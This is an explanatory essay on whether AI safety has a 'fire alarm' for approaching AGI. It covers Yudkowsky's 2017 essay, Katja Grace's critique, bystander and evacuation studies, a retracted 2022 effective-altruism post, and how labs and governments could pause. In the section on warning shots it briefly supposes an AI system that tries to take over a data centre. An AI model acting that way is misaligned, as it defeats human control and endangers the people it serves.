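# Short-timelines fire alarms in AI safety: what counts as one, and why it must come early enough to act on

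## What is meant by a fire alarm for AI?

In AI safety, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that dangerous AI is near and that it is acceptable to act on this. The term comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published on 13 October 2017 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute. He accepted that there would be signs of artificial general intelligence approaching, but argued that none of them would settle the matter for everyone at once. He concluded that people who wait for such a sign will wait until they can no longer help much.

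Some readers have tried to create the missing alarm themselves. In April 2022, a forum post, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), asked the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much work on AI risk, to raise one deliberately. Its author withdrew the call within days.

### AGI, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. More precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with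 the kinds of tests psychologists give people. A system could plausibly meet one standard years before the other.

"Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. A person with short timelines expects AGI, or AI that is dangerously capable in some other way, within a few years. Forecasts vary widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. They also note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect AGI in one to four years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now says two to three years.

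Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last days to months. If takeoff lasted only weeks, the arrival of human-level AI would be much less useful as a warning.

### The argument of the 2017 essay

Yudkowsky starts with a puzzle about ordinary fire alarms. They mostly go off when nothing is burning, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence of a fire. Yet people leave when they hear an alarm, while in a group they may well stay seated when they see smoke, as students did in a 1968 experiment.

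His explanation is that people misread their own hesitation. They think they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure whether the others think so, and nobody wants to be the one who panics over nothing. The alarm takes that worry away. Everybody hears it, everybody knows that the others hear it, and whoever gets up and walks out will not look foolish. (Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes this account even for real fires; Grace (2021) argues that few things have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, fires included.)

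On this view, there will be many signs that AGI is approaching, but no fire alarm. One reason is that people often misjudge how much intelligence a task requires, and the impressive-sounding tasks that machines achieve first tend to be the ones people misjudged most. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they learned more about chess, which turned out to need only narrow techniques. After any such milestone, a sceptic can reasonably say that the task was easier than it looked. Sceptics can keep giving this reply because it is sometimes right.

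The signs that sceptical researchers said would convince them AGI was close do not help much either. Yudkowsky collected three from their articles: seeing how to build AGI with present tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, and talking to an AI that struck them as really smart. He thought all three would come just before AGI arrived or afterwards. Researchers at the frontier always work on what is hard for them, so their work always feels difficult, and even inventors have badly misjudged how close their own inventions were.

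The essay offers a test for readers who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right thing to do at those odds. If acting then feels easy, they were held back by other people's views rather than by the uncertainty.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that anyone who means to work on the problem should start without permission. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* reprinted the essay's forecast that people who wait for an agreed sign will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

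Events in September 2026 put the prediction to a fairly hard test. On the 3rd, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Within days, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 8 September 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

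The two men's claims, which might seem the most likely of any to work as an alarm, started an argument about definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. The researchers Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* held more than two views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the term was fashionable, wants a system that learns far more from far less data. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, had been using Astra and found it fast but without a creative spark. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) found much the same disagreement in Australia.

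People could therefore still dispute the sign, as Yudkowsky had said they would. But his essay imagined prominent researchers continuing to insist, in the last years before AGI, that it was remote and that fear of it was silly. In 2026, some of the most prominent people in the industry were instead the first to say that AGI had arrived. They presented this as an announcement rather than a warning, and Brockman closed the briefing by welcoming everyone to the new era.

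### Informing people and coordinating them

An alarm can inform people about a danger. It can also coordinate them by letting each person learn what the others know, and therefore what they are likely to do. Conflating these two functions causes much confusion.

The second job depends on common knowledge: everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the teacher will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that the whole class knows.

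A puzzle in the same entry shows how saying aloud what everyone already knows can change what people do. Some friends are eating barbecued ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but their own, so everyone knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says that a bell will ring repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped their face. At the first ring, nobody moves. At the second, both messy diners wipe their faces, because each has reasoned, "If I were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring." The announcement gave nobody a new fact about the faces, but without it neither diner would have wiped.

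Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built an economic model in which the two jobs appear side by side. Many people each choose an action. They want it to fit the true state of the world, and they also want it to be close to what the others choose; a number r, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of that second wish. Everyone sees one public signal, with precision α, and each person also has a private signal, with precision β. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the noise, so a higher number means a more reliable signal.) Somebody who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of

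α / (α + β).

In the model's equilibrium people give it

α / (α + β(1 − r)),

which is larger whenever r is above zero. Say the private signal is three times as precise as the public one. A pure truth-seeker then gives the public signal a weight of 25%. With r at 0.8, the weight is 62.5%.

This model comes close to formalizing Yudkowsky's puzzle. The alarm is the poor public signal, each person's own reading of the smoke is the good private one, and people who care enough about what others do will follow the alarm. Nobody in the model is irrational or afraid of embarrassment, so the effect can occur even if the essay is wrong about psychology. Morris and Shin meant their result as a caution that errors in public signals do outsized damage because people rely on those signals so heavily. It is less clear how far this caution applies to AI. In their model, trying to match others is a zero-sum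 contest with no benefit to society as a whole. With AI, acting together probably is beneficial, because a laboratory that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a rival.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Writers on AI risk often use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" to mean the same thing. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry on an educational site about AI risk, distinguishes them. A fire alarm is an event which signals that AGI may be imminent. It concerns what AI can do, and nothing has to go wrong. A warning shot involves damage or misbehaviour. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces that term to a 2019 article by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and gives the example of an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it can do much harm. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was a warning shot for the nuclear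 industry, and changed how Americans saw the risks of reactors.

Even careful writers define "warning shot" differently. Some count any AI-caused event that raises concern, and others count only a disaster with mass deaths. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry is strict and requires a global catastrophe. A broad definition is more useful for discussing fire alarms, with a warning shot being a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act.

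People learn from a fire alarm that AGI is near, and from a warning shot that AI is dangerous. A fairly stupid system could cause a deadly accident, which would be little evidence of how close AGI is, and a very capable system could behave impeccably at first and cause harm only later. A single event might be both a fire alarm and a warning shot if everyone drew both conclusions from it.

AISafety.info gives the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be a fire alarm if people already widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system missed gold by one point. By November 2026 AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for 167 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*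 (2026) concluded that a threshold had clearly been crossed, but that this was not yet the Singularity because humans still set the agenda. Although the mathematics had gone far beyond the olympiad, AISafety.info's condition was still unmet because nobody had agreed beforehand on what such a feat would mean.

### Four tests for a candidate alarm

Yudkowsky predicted that no fire alarm for AGI would appear, which leaves open whether someone could build one. *Let's build a fire alarm for AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes building one that detects when AGI is imminent, is loud, and is as simple as a single number. Its model is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used for decades to express nuclear danger as minutes before midnight. The post's requirements are sensible, but they leave out what anyone should do when the number changes. The response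 is easy to overlook because people in a burning building already know to take the stairs.

With that added, there are four things to ask of anything that might serve as a fire alarm for AI.

1. Is it clear?
2. Is it early enough?
3. Does everyone see that everyone else has seen it?
4. Is it tied to an action?

A clear sign is one that a reasonable sceptic cannot explain away. Fixing its meaning in advance helps a great deal. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider once AI can finish multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. People could still dispute the measurements, but they would have less to dispute than they do with "AGI".

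A sign is early enough if it leaves time for an effective response before the point of no return, after which nobody can avert a catastrophe. But earlier signs are easier to dispute. The only unmistakable sign Yudkowsky allowed for was a running AGI, which would probably come far too late.

The third question is about common knowledge. If every laboratory has privately seen a worrying test result but each believes that only it knows, they may still fail to coordinate.

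An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once used AGI as a contractual trigger, so declaring AGI had a consequence fixed in advance, though a commercial one rather than a safety measure. Siegler relates that when reporters asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

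## Do people need permission to act on a danger?

A signal that makes it acceptable to act is useful only if people who already suspect a danger hold back because of how acting would look. Yudkowsky's evidence that they do comes mostly from one social psychology experiment, now nearly sixty years old.

### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who had been told to stay calm and do nothing, and the rest sat in groups of three real subjects.

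Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who were with the two actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%), and the other five groups stayed seated even when the smoke made them cough.

The group result is worse than it looks, because three people have three chances to produce one report. If each acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them reports is 1 − (1 − p)³. If p is 75%, that chance is over 98%. The observed 38% implies a p of about one in seven, not far above the figure with the actors. Ordinary strangers discouraged each other from reporting nearly as much as people who were deliberately feigning calm. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and 38% is too big to put down to chance.

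People also noticed the smoke more slowly when they were with others. A student alone typically spotted it within five seconds, while in a group the first person to spot it typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people look around freely when alone but avoid doing so among strangers.

Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke all said they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and several thought it was smog that the experimenters had added to simulate a city. Two, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and neither seemed bothered by this. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room, but that can't be right, because students were much less likely to report the smoke when others were present.

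The standard explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is uneasy but keeps a calm face while checking whether the others look worried. Everyone therefore sees calm faces and takes them as evidence that the smoke is harmless, and the group settles on a view that most of its members would not have reached alone.

People in a group may fail to respond to signs of a fire for two reasons. They may suspect a fire but keep still to avoid looking frightened, or they may conclude from the calm around them that there is no fire. Yudkowsky stresses the embarrassment, while Latané and Darley leaned towards the mistaken conclusion. The difference matters for AI because permission to act helps only people held back by embarrassment. People who see no danger need to hear that somebody else is worried.

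The students' own explanations fit an honest mistake better than embarrassment, though people so wrong about their neighbours' influence are unreliable about their own motives. An experiment on a different kind of emergency also counts against embarrassment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had subjects overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Subjects who thought nobody else could hear it were much more likely to help than those who thought four others were listening, and on average reacted in less than a third of the time. The supposed listeners could not see what the subject did, so there was nobody to look foolish in front of. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that someone else will deal with the problem.

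### Grace's case against the metaphor

In her essay *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace accepts that people are slower to act on a danger when others are present. She doubts that an alarm is what gets them to act, in fires or in other situations.

Grace's evidence about fires is vivid but rather mixed in quality. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, in which an alarm also rang, the lone subject jumped up to investigate, while the subjects among actors stayed where they were. The professor in the film told Grace that the experiment was genuine but that the team never wrote it up. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, some growing more nervous, and then moved very quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert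 Grace cites, diners who had paid for their meals could smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace also collected a month of tweets about alarms that everybody was ignoring.

Grace then asks what a fire alarm could make common knowledge. It can't be that there is a fire, because most alarms go off without one. It can hardly be a particular low probability of fire, because almost nobody knows the figure. And because people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that the others will think it fine to leave. So that isn't common knowledge either, since common knowledge requires everyone to know that everyone knows.

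That last argument requires too much certainty. Drivers go on green without strict common knowledge that the cross traffic will stop, since some people run red lights. Fairly high confidence in one another is enough. But this makes an alarm's power a matter of degree, which is the point Grace cares about most.

She guesses that alarms mainly help by alerting people who don't yet know about the fire, because they are asleep or in another part of the building. An alarm is also evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement, so somebody who gets up to check after a bell rings looks sensible, while the same person sniffing the air may look fussy. The noise is horrible, which gives even the fearless a reason to go outside. Schools and dormitories also have a rule that everyone must leave, and an authority who will be cross with anyone who stays. The dean who wrote the rule did so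 long beforehand and at a safe distance, so had no fear to be embarrassed about.

Grace also offers several rival explanations for the inaction. She uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered by the presence of others, whatever the reason. People may not want to look odd in any way, fearful or otherwise. They may like doing what others are doing, or feel that acting differently amounts to starting a fight or making a scene. Walking out may also be a bid for others to follow. Someone who leaves is then claiming to be a person the group would follow, and if nobody does, everyone sees the claim fail.

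Grace supports this with situations that feel just as paralysing but have nothing to do with fear. She thinks that if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, it would still be hard to get up and leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire. It is also hard to correct a professor's equation, or to tell a large party on its way to a Japanese restaurant that Italian food would suit everyone better. She also describes something like a test, in which a person on the way out remarks that they are unreasonably cautious. If people stay because they are afraid of looking scared, the remark should make leaving harder, since it is a confession. If they stay because they are afraid of trying to lead and not being followed, it should make leaving easier, because nobody then has to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier, but an experiment would be better evidence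 and easy to run.

She also considers whether groups are right to be calmer. Three people who all doubt that the smoke is dangerous have better grounds for staying than one person does, and nobody in the smoke experiment was in danger. This would be a good defence if the three had told each other what they thought. But to the extent that each was hiding unease, the others were wrong to treat that person's apparent calm as evidence of safety.

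Grace finds few alarms of any kind outside buildings. For the ozone layer, the nearest thing to one was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Several national bans on the chemicals responsible seem to have followed, but small groups had already been worried and investigating. The Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA began with a few scientists who were uneasy about certain experiments, and other scientists opposed this group until the end. Even Hiroshima, which nobody could have missed, had not produced an agreed response three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

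Grace thinks concern instead builds gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and says yes, maybe, and somebody goes to look. A few people call the problem early and bear the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person to join them. Eventually a whole group approves of worrying. Concern can also fade as people respond to each other. Grace was once standing in a foreign square with colleagues when they heard an enormous bang. They joked about bombs, answered the jokes with more jokes, and moved on to other topics while she quietly looked it up on her phone.

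Grace's history, which she admits comes from quick reading, shows that people can act without an alarm, but not that they act in time. Her list also includes climate change and covid, neither of which is good evidence that gradual escalation works. If natural alarms are rare for every danger, that may mean that humanity responds late to most of them. Grace partly concedes this for AI in a footnote, where she says that she is more worried than average and that people will act together later than she would choose, "and I suspect too late".

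So the two disagree less about AI than about what to do in the meantime. Yudkowsky wants people to stop waiting. Grace thinks that the lack of an alarm is no reason by itself to start running, and that people should read the evidence as it comes in, correct for their own bias towards calm, and make it easier for others to speak. Of her sixteen suggestions, several concern who goes first and in what company:

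- A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to make people put a project down.
- People far from the scene could write cautious rules in advance, when caution costs them no face.
- Someone with a worry could raise it with one friend, then with a few, and only then with a whole room.
- Researchers could supply evidence that others can cite in their own defence, such as a survey Grace helped to run, in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%.

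She also suggests building an alarm for AI. People invented fire alarms and the drills that go with them. On her account, AI lacks an alarm because nobody has installed one, not because of anything about AI itself.

### How fast people leave when an alarm rings

Evacuation records are better evidence about real alarms than tweets are. *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, compiles records of 13,591 people in 9 fires and 103 drills across 16 countries. It covers how long people took to start leaving after the first alarm or other sign of trouble. A selection of the averages shows how widely this delay varies.

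| Place | Event | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cinemas and theatres | Drills with an alarm or voice message | 18 to 56 seconds |
| Shops | Drills with an alarm | 25 seconds to 1.5 minutes |
| Offices | Drills with an alarm or voice message | 28 seconds to 2.7 minutes |
| Apartments | Drills with a working alarm | 1.5 to 3.3 minutes |
| Apartments | Drills with a poorly working alarm | 8 and 10 minutes |
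| Apartments | Early-morning fires with an alarm | 11 and 13 minutes |
| World Trade Center, 1993 | Fire, no alarm | 11 and 28 minutes |
| High-rise hotels | Fires, no alarm | 21 and 74 minutes |

The cinema results are the hardest for Grace to explain. An audience sits in rows, mostly among strangers, and everybody can see who stands up, so a cinema seems as likely a place as any for people to be groupstruck. Yet people started moving in under a minute on average. Forssberg, Kjellström and colleagues (2019), in *The Variation of Pre-movement Time in Building Evacuation*, studied 40 unannounced evacuations, 30 of them in cinemas, and found that, typically, many people react quickly and a minority linger. Neither set of figures is a clean test, because the delays are for people who left, and anyone who ignored the alarm completely may be missing. There is also no comparison with how people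 in the same cinemas would respond to smoke without an alarm.

The apartment drills come closer to a comparison. Four of them, in Canadian buildings of six or seven floors, come from a single original study. Residents took about three minutes on average to start leaving where the alarm worked, and eight to ten where it worked badly. *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (Proulx, 1994) describes drills in four such buildings, quite possibly the same ones. A memo had told residents to expect a drill that week. They started leaving between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm began, though most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes.

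A working alarm evidently makes a large difference. But people in their own apartments have no strangers to look foolish in front of, so they probably left sooner just because they could hear the alarm, as Grace would predict.

Comparing the fires that had no alarm with the drills is much less informative, because the fires were real emergencies in very tall buildings, and a few people who stayed for hours can raise an average a lot. Lovreglio and colleagues say they could not establish what caused the differences. Even so, the data make it hard to argue that people mostly ignore alarms. No one has measured how much of the effect comes from common knowledge and how much from information, habit and noise.

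### Whether bystanders help

In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky wrote that larger groups are less likely to act in an emergency, "not just individually, but collectively". The claim about individuals has held up well. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a literature review, describes many studies in which an individual was less likely to help when others were present.

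The part about groups has held up less well. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, re-examined a 1981 analysis of more than 50 studies, found a small arithmetical error in it, and separated two kinds of group. When bystanders knew about each other but could not see or talk to each other, a victim's chance of getting help from somebody rose from 80% with one bystander to 93% with five. (The group figures are estimates, since the other bystanders in these studies were imaginary.) When bystanders were together, group size made almost no difference. Groups of two helped 51% of the time and groups of five 58%, against 61% for people alone. The older method, which combines groups of all sizes, still shows that people in a room together helped somewhat less often than a lone bystander.

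On these figures, the smoke experiment, where groups did half as well as individuals, is an extreme case. But Stalder's split also supports Yudkowsky's argument. Bystanders who can't see each other can still leave it to someone else to act, but evidently that isn't enough to cancel the advantage of having more people who could act. The advantage disappears when people can see each other doing nothing, much as we'd expect from pluralistic ignorance.

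Research on real emergencies is even more favourable to crowds. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using camera footage, reports that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents of public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Larger groups were better at calming things down. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and interprets the 2011 review as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and can even reverse.

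This is consistent with the smoke experiment. People watching a fight can tell that it is a fight, but the students had to decide what the smoke was, and their neighbours' calm misled them. Evidence about AI risk is much more like the smoke. If people help readily once a danger is plain, ambiguity holds them back more than cowardice or indifference does, and clearer evidence might partly achieve what Yudkowsky thought required permission.

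Most of the early experiments also used strangers. *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer, 1983) found that people in close-knit groups were more likely to help when there were more bystanders. Many AI researchers know each other, which ought to make them more likely to act on a danger. But close-knit groups also enforce their norms, and in a field where the norm is to avoid sounding alarmist, closeness might make people less likely to act.

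### From a few minutes to several years

The best-supported part of Yudkowsky's argument is that people in a group tend to show less worry than they feel, which misleads the others. His claim that they need an alarm before they will act is much weaker, since Asilomar happened without one. His advice to act without waiting can still be right, but the case for it depends on how late a gradual response would be, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't measure.

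The students had only a few minutes among strangers, whereas people who work on AI have years to talk, publish and change their minds. One frank remark is enough to stop a group from pretending to be calm, so pluralistic ignorance should be harder to sustain among them. It can still cause delay, though nobody has measured how much. A two-year delay would be tolerable if AGI were thirty years away, but could be fatal if it were three years away.

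Institutions also have reasons for inaction that the students did not. The students would have lost nothing by leaving the room to report the smoke. A company that stops training a model loses revenue and may lose its place to a rival. Its directors may carry on for that reason even if they would feel no embarrassment about acting on the danger, and permission would not help much in that case. But an institution, unlike three strangers filling in a questionnaire, can settle in advance who decides, on what evidence, and what everyone must then do.

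The experiment probably applies most directly to meetings inside institutions. A dozen people might look at an odd test result that may mean nothing, each slightly worried and waiting to see whether anyone else is. For such cases, Grace suggests having people discuss the question in pairs before anyone speaks to the whole room.

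## What would it mean to pull the alarm?

In April 2022, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* sought somebody with the authority to sound an alarm about AI, but offered no settled response.

### The call to effective altruists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) describes how the movement began at the grassroots, among vegans and people who gave away most of their earnings, and in about ten years became an arm of big philanthropy, with billionaire donors and well-paid professionals. By 2022 its leaders had money and people to redirect, which is presumably why the author appealed to them.

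A single week of research news prompted the post. Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and other results showed language models directing robots through long sequences of actions. The author thought it more than 30% likely that such systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, just from faster chips and companies giving the work priority. (An earlier wording, which survives in a reader's quotation in the thread, forecast AGI in two to five years and had a fast takeoff already under way. The author dropped the claim about takeoff after a reader objected that AI was not yet speeding up its own improvement.)

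The author wanted the whole EA community to switch quickly to advocacy among AI researchers. The message would then reach the major laboratories in the United States, Britain and China and build support for restrictions on computing power, so that nobody would release an AI agent without a reliable off switch.

It was less clear who should start. The author wondered whether it should be Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. A reader pointed out that Karnofsky's wife was president of Anthropic, an AI company in which the couple held equity, and that Karnofsky had told an interviewer, "I'm as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be".

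The post was meant to coordinate people rather than inform them. When a reader complained that it didn't justify its claims, the author agreed and explained that it was for people who had already reached the same view. Another reader asked what to read to see why the papers mattered so much. The author said they had no time to write that up, and also worried that a full explanation would give irresponsible people a research plan. One reply was that, given the stakes, it was hard to believe the author was too busy. Although the post was a call to raise an alarm, it also reassured readers that anyone it frightened had "permission to listen to everyone else" for now.

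On 10 April the author retracted the call, though not the forecast, and apologised, describing the post as rash. It lacked clear goals and had been written in exasperation at the week's news. Pulling the alarm was unlikely to produce the careful joint effort the problem needed. It was also unclear whether AGI built in this way could improve itself very quickly, which was the main danger such an alarm would warn about.

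### What readers objected to

The most damaging objection was that the post had no plan. A reader who knew some of EA's leaders offered to argue for any strategy that looked likely to work, but feared that the community would use up its influence on something vague and perhaps stop thinking carefully. The author had little to say against this.

Further down, the author proposed a rough plan to monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could assemble a data centre's worth, educate experts en masse, and stigmatise the work in the way human experimentation is stigmatised. The author claimed that this would "buy ourselves a decade easily" and would require only the American and Chinese governments and a few others. Sceptics answered that those two governments see each other as rivals in this field. The author replied that a country would gain nothing by breaking ranks and building an uncontrollable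 AGI, because its people would die along with everyone else.

But another reader said that a country could gain a great deal from systems that stop just short of AGI, and the author agreed that nobody would be persuaded not to build those. A halt would therefore need a line between the acceptable systems and the fatal ones. The author suggested calling the fatal ones "unbounded utility maximizers", and the reader asked how people would know whether a given system was one.

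Someone else worried that if the alarm worked, governments eager to show they were doing everything they could would rush out badly aimed bans and shift power from researchers to agencies over which effective altruists had no influence. The author conceded the risk and urged anyone planning an independent effort to coordinate it centrally. Coordination doesn't really answer the objection, because the people who sound an alarm have little control over how governments respond, however well they work together.

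Readers also expected people with different timelines to work at cross purposes. One suggested a trade in which people with long timelines would work on short-timelines projects for three years and, if the world was still there, get fifteen years of help in return, but doubted that anyone would give up so much. The author thought that global coordination had to start at once even if the world turned out to have fifteen years. *Enough about AI timelines*, a later post by a supporter of pausing AI development, goes further and argues that a strong intervention shouldn't depend on every small change in the forecasts. This is fair for somebody who thinks a pause is justified on any timeline, but less useful to a funder who has to choose between a two-year project and a ten-year one.

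Several readers wanted to approach decision-makers rather than the public, since public opinion changes slowly and an aroused public might tie the experts' hands. The author said that "public advocacy" had been the wrong phrase and changed the post to ask for advocacy among experts. Another reader feared the cost of waiting: if ordinary people began protesting first, AI researchers might come to see AI risk as the complaint of outsiders who didn't understand the technology. (Two more readers made their disagreement concrete by offering a bet.)

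A year later, when ChatGPT had plugins that connected it to the internet, a commenter judged that the sentiment behind the alarm had been "entirely warranted", even if the plan would not have helped. Three years after the post, another wrote that it had been right and its critics wrong, and that EA would plausibly be in a better place if it had spent its influence on warning people about short timelines. The forecast's seven years don't end until April 2029, but it has held up well so far. That doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which was that the post gave no usable instructions.

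### Sounder, audience, instruction and exit

Everyone in a building knows who can sound the fire alarm, who should respond, what they should do and where they should go, but nobody has settled any of this for AI.

Anyone in a building may pull the fire alarm, because people have agreed to respond to it whoever pulls it. Effective altruists have no such agreement. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, an essay on the movement's forum, describes decision-making power as only partly centralised, although many people think the movement is highly centralised. It warns that people may leave gaps unfilled because they assume the central figures are in charge of everything. This is much like the diffusion of responsibility in the bystander experiments, but across a whole movement.

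Another problem is that a public warning about AI reaches a wider audience than a fire alarm, which is heard mostly by people in the building. Researchers, funders, officials and everyone else get the warning at once, and they may draw different conclusions from it. One reader of the 2022 post imagined somebody who accepts that AI could transform civilisation within ten years but not that controlling it is very hard. The warning would give that person a reason to build it faster.

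In a fire, everyone gets the same instruction, which is to leave. The post's instructions, such as not building these systems and not making it easier for others to build them, were for AI researchers, although its title addressed the leaders of EA. A funder, a chip manufacturer and a minister would each need different instructions.

The exit is the hardest part of the fire alarm analogy to apply to AI. Somebody who walks out of a burning building is safe whether or not others follow, but the staff of a laboratory that stops work on dangerous AI are still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Stopping protects people only if nearly everyone stops. Even then it only delays the danger, and somebody has to use the delay to make AI safe.

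### Five ways to pull

"Pulling the alarm" could refer to at least five different acts, and the 2022 post treated several of them as one. EA would change its priorities, which was meant to get experts to speak up, which was meant to get laboratories and governments to restrict computing power. The post asked EA's leaders for the first step, but nearly all of the benefit depended on the restrictions.

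A group can most easily change its own priorities. Funders can redirect their grants and heads of organisations can redirect their staff, though in a loose movement nobody can redirect everyone. They would need to know beforehand which projects could absorb more people and money. The 2022 author thought that at least $10 billion was available for AI safety. Others in the thread replied that organisations had limited staff time for hiring and mentoring, and that very fast growth tends to wreck their culture. If the alarm proved false, the group would lose some years of other work and some of its reputation, but most of the world would hardly notice.

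Experts can go public without anyone's permission, so this is the fastest option and probably the easiest to do badly. A useful warning would include a specific request and evidence that other experts can check. Experts inside companies also need protection. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, staff can report breaches anonymously. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. Employees are much better off with these protections in writing before they are worried. Even a well-prepared warning may fail if famous people contradict it. One reader in 2022 expected Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to answer any alarm by calling for faster development.

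A laboratory that stops a project has a much clearer chain of command. At Anthropic, a designated officer approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models, based on the company's risk assessments. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A laboratory should also decide in advance how much evidence is enough to stop, what happens to a half-trained model and the customers waiting for it, and what would allow work to resume.

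The main danger of stopping alone is that a less careful rival takes the lead, which is Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to do it. The company does promise to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its own researchers or greatly accelerate AI progress) if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that it has contained the risk. It also promises a delay if every competitor near that level can show this and Anthropic can't yet match them. In a close race with careless rivals, when people would most want an alarm to work, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

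A government with emergency powers could bind every laboratory on its territory at once, including the careless ones. Ministers can do this only if a law already gives them the power, and a law written for floods or wars may not suit a training run. They would also need to know where the large data centres are and employ people who can tell whether a company has really stopped. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits company safety frameworks with laying the groundwork for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic says these measures require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Such plans would help an official in an emergency, but they are not an order to stop.

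A government that has prepared none of this will have to improvise, and it is reasonable to fear that it will pass hasty, badly aimed bans. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes a remedy proposed by a group of prominent researchers, a blueprint that maps conditions such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm to candidate policies in advance. Legislators could also put an end date on any emergency measure, since governments are often slow to give up such powers.

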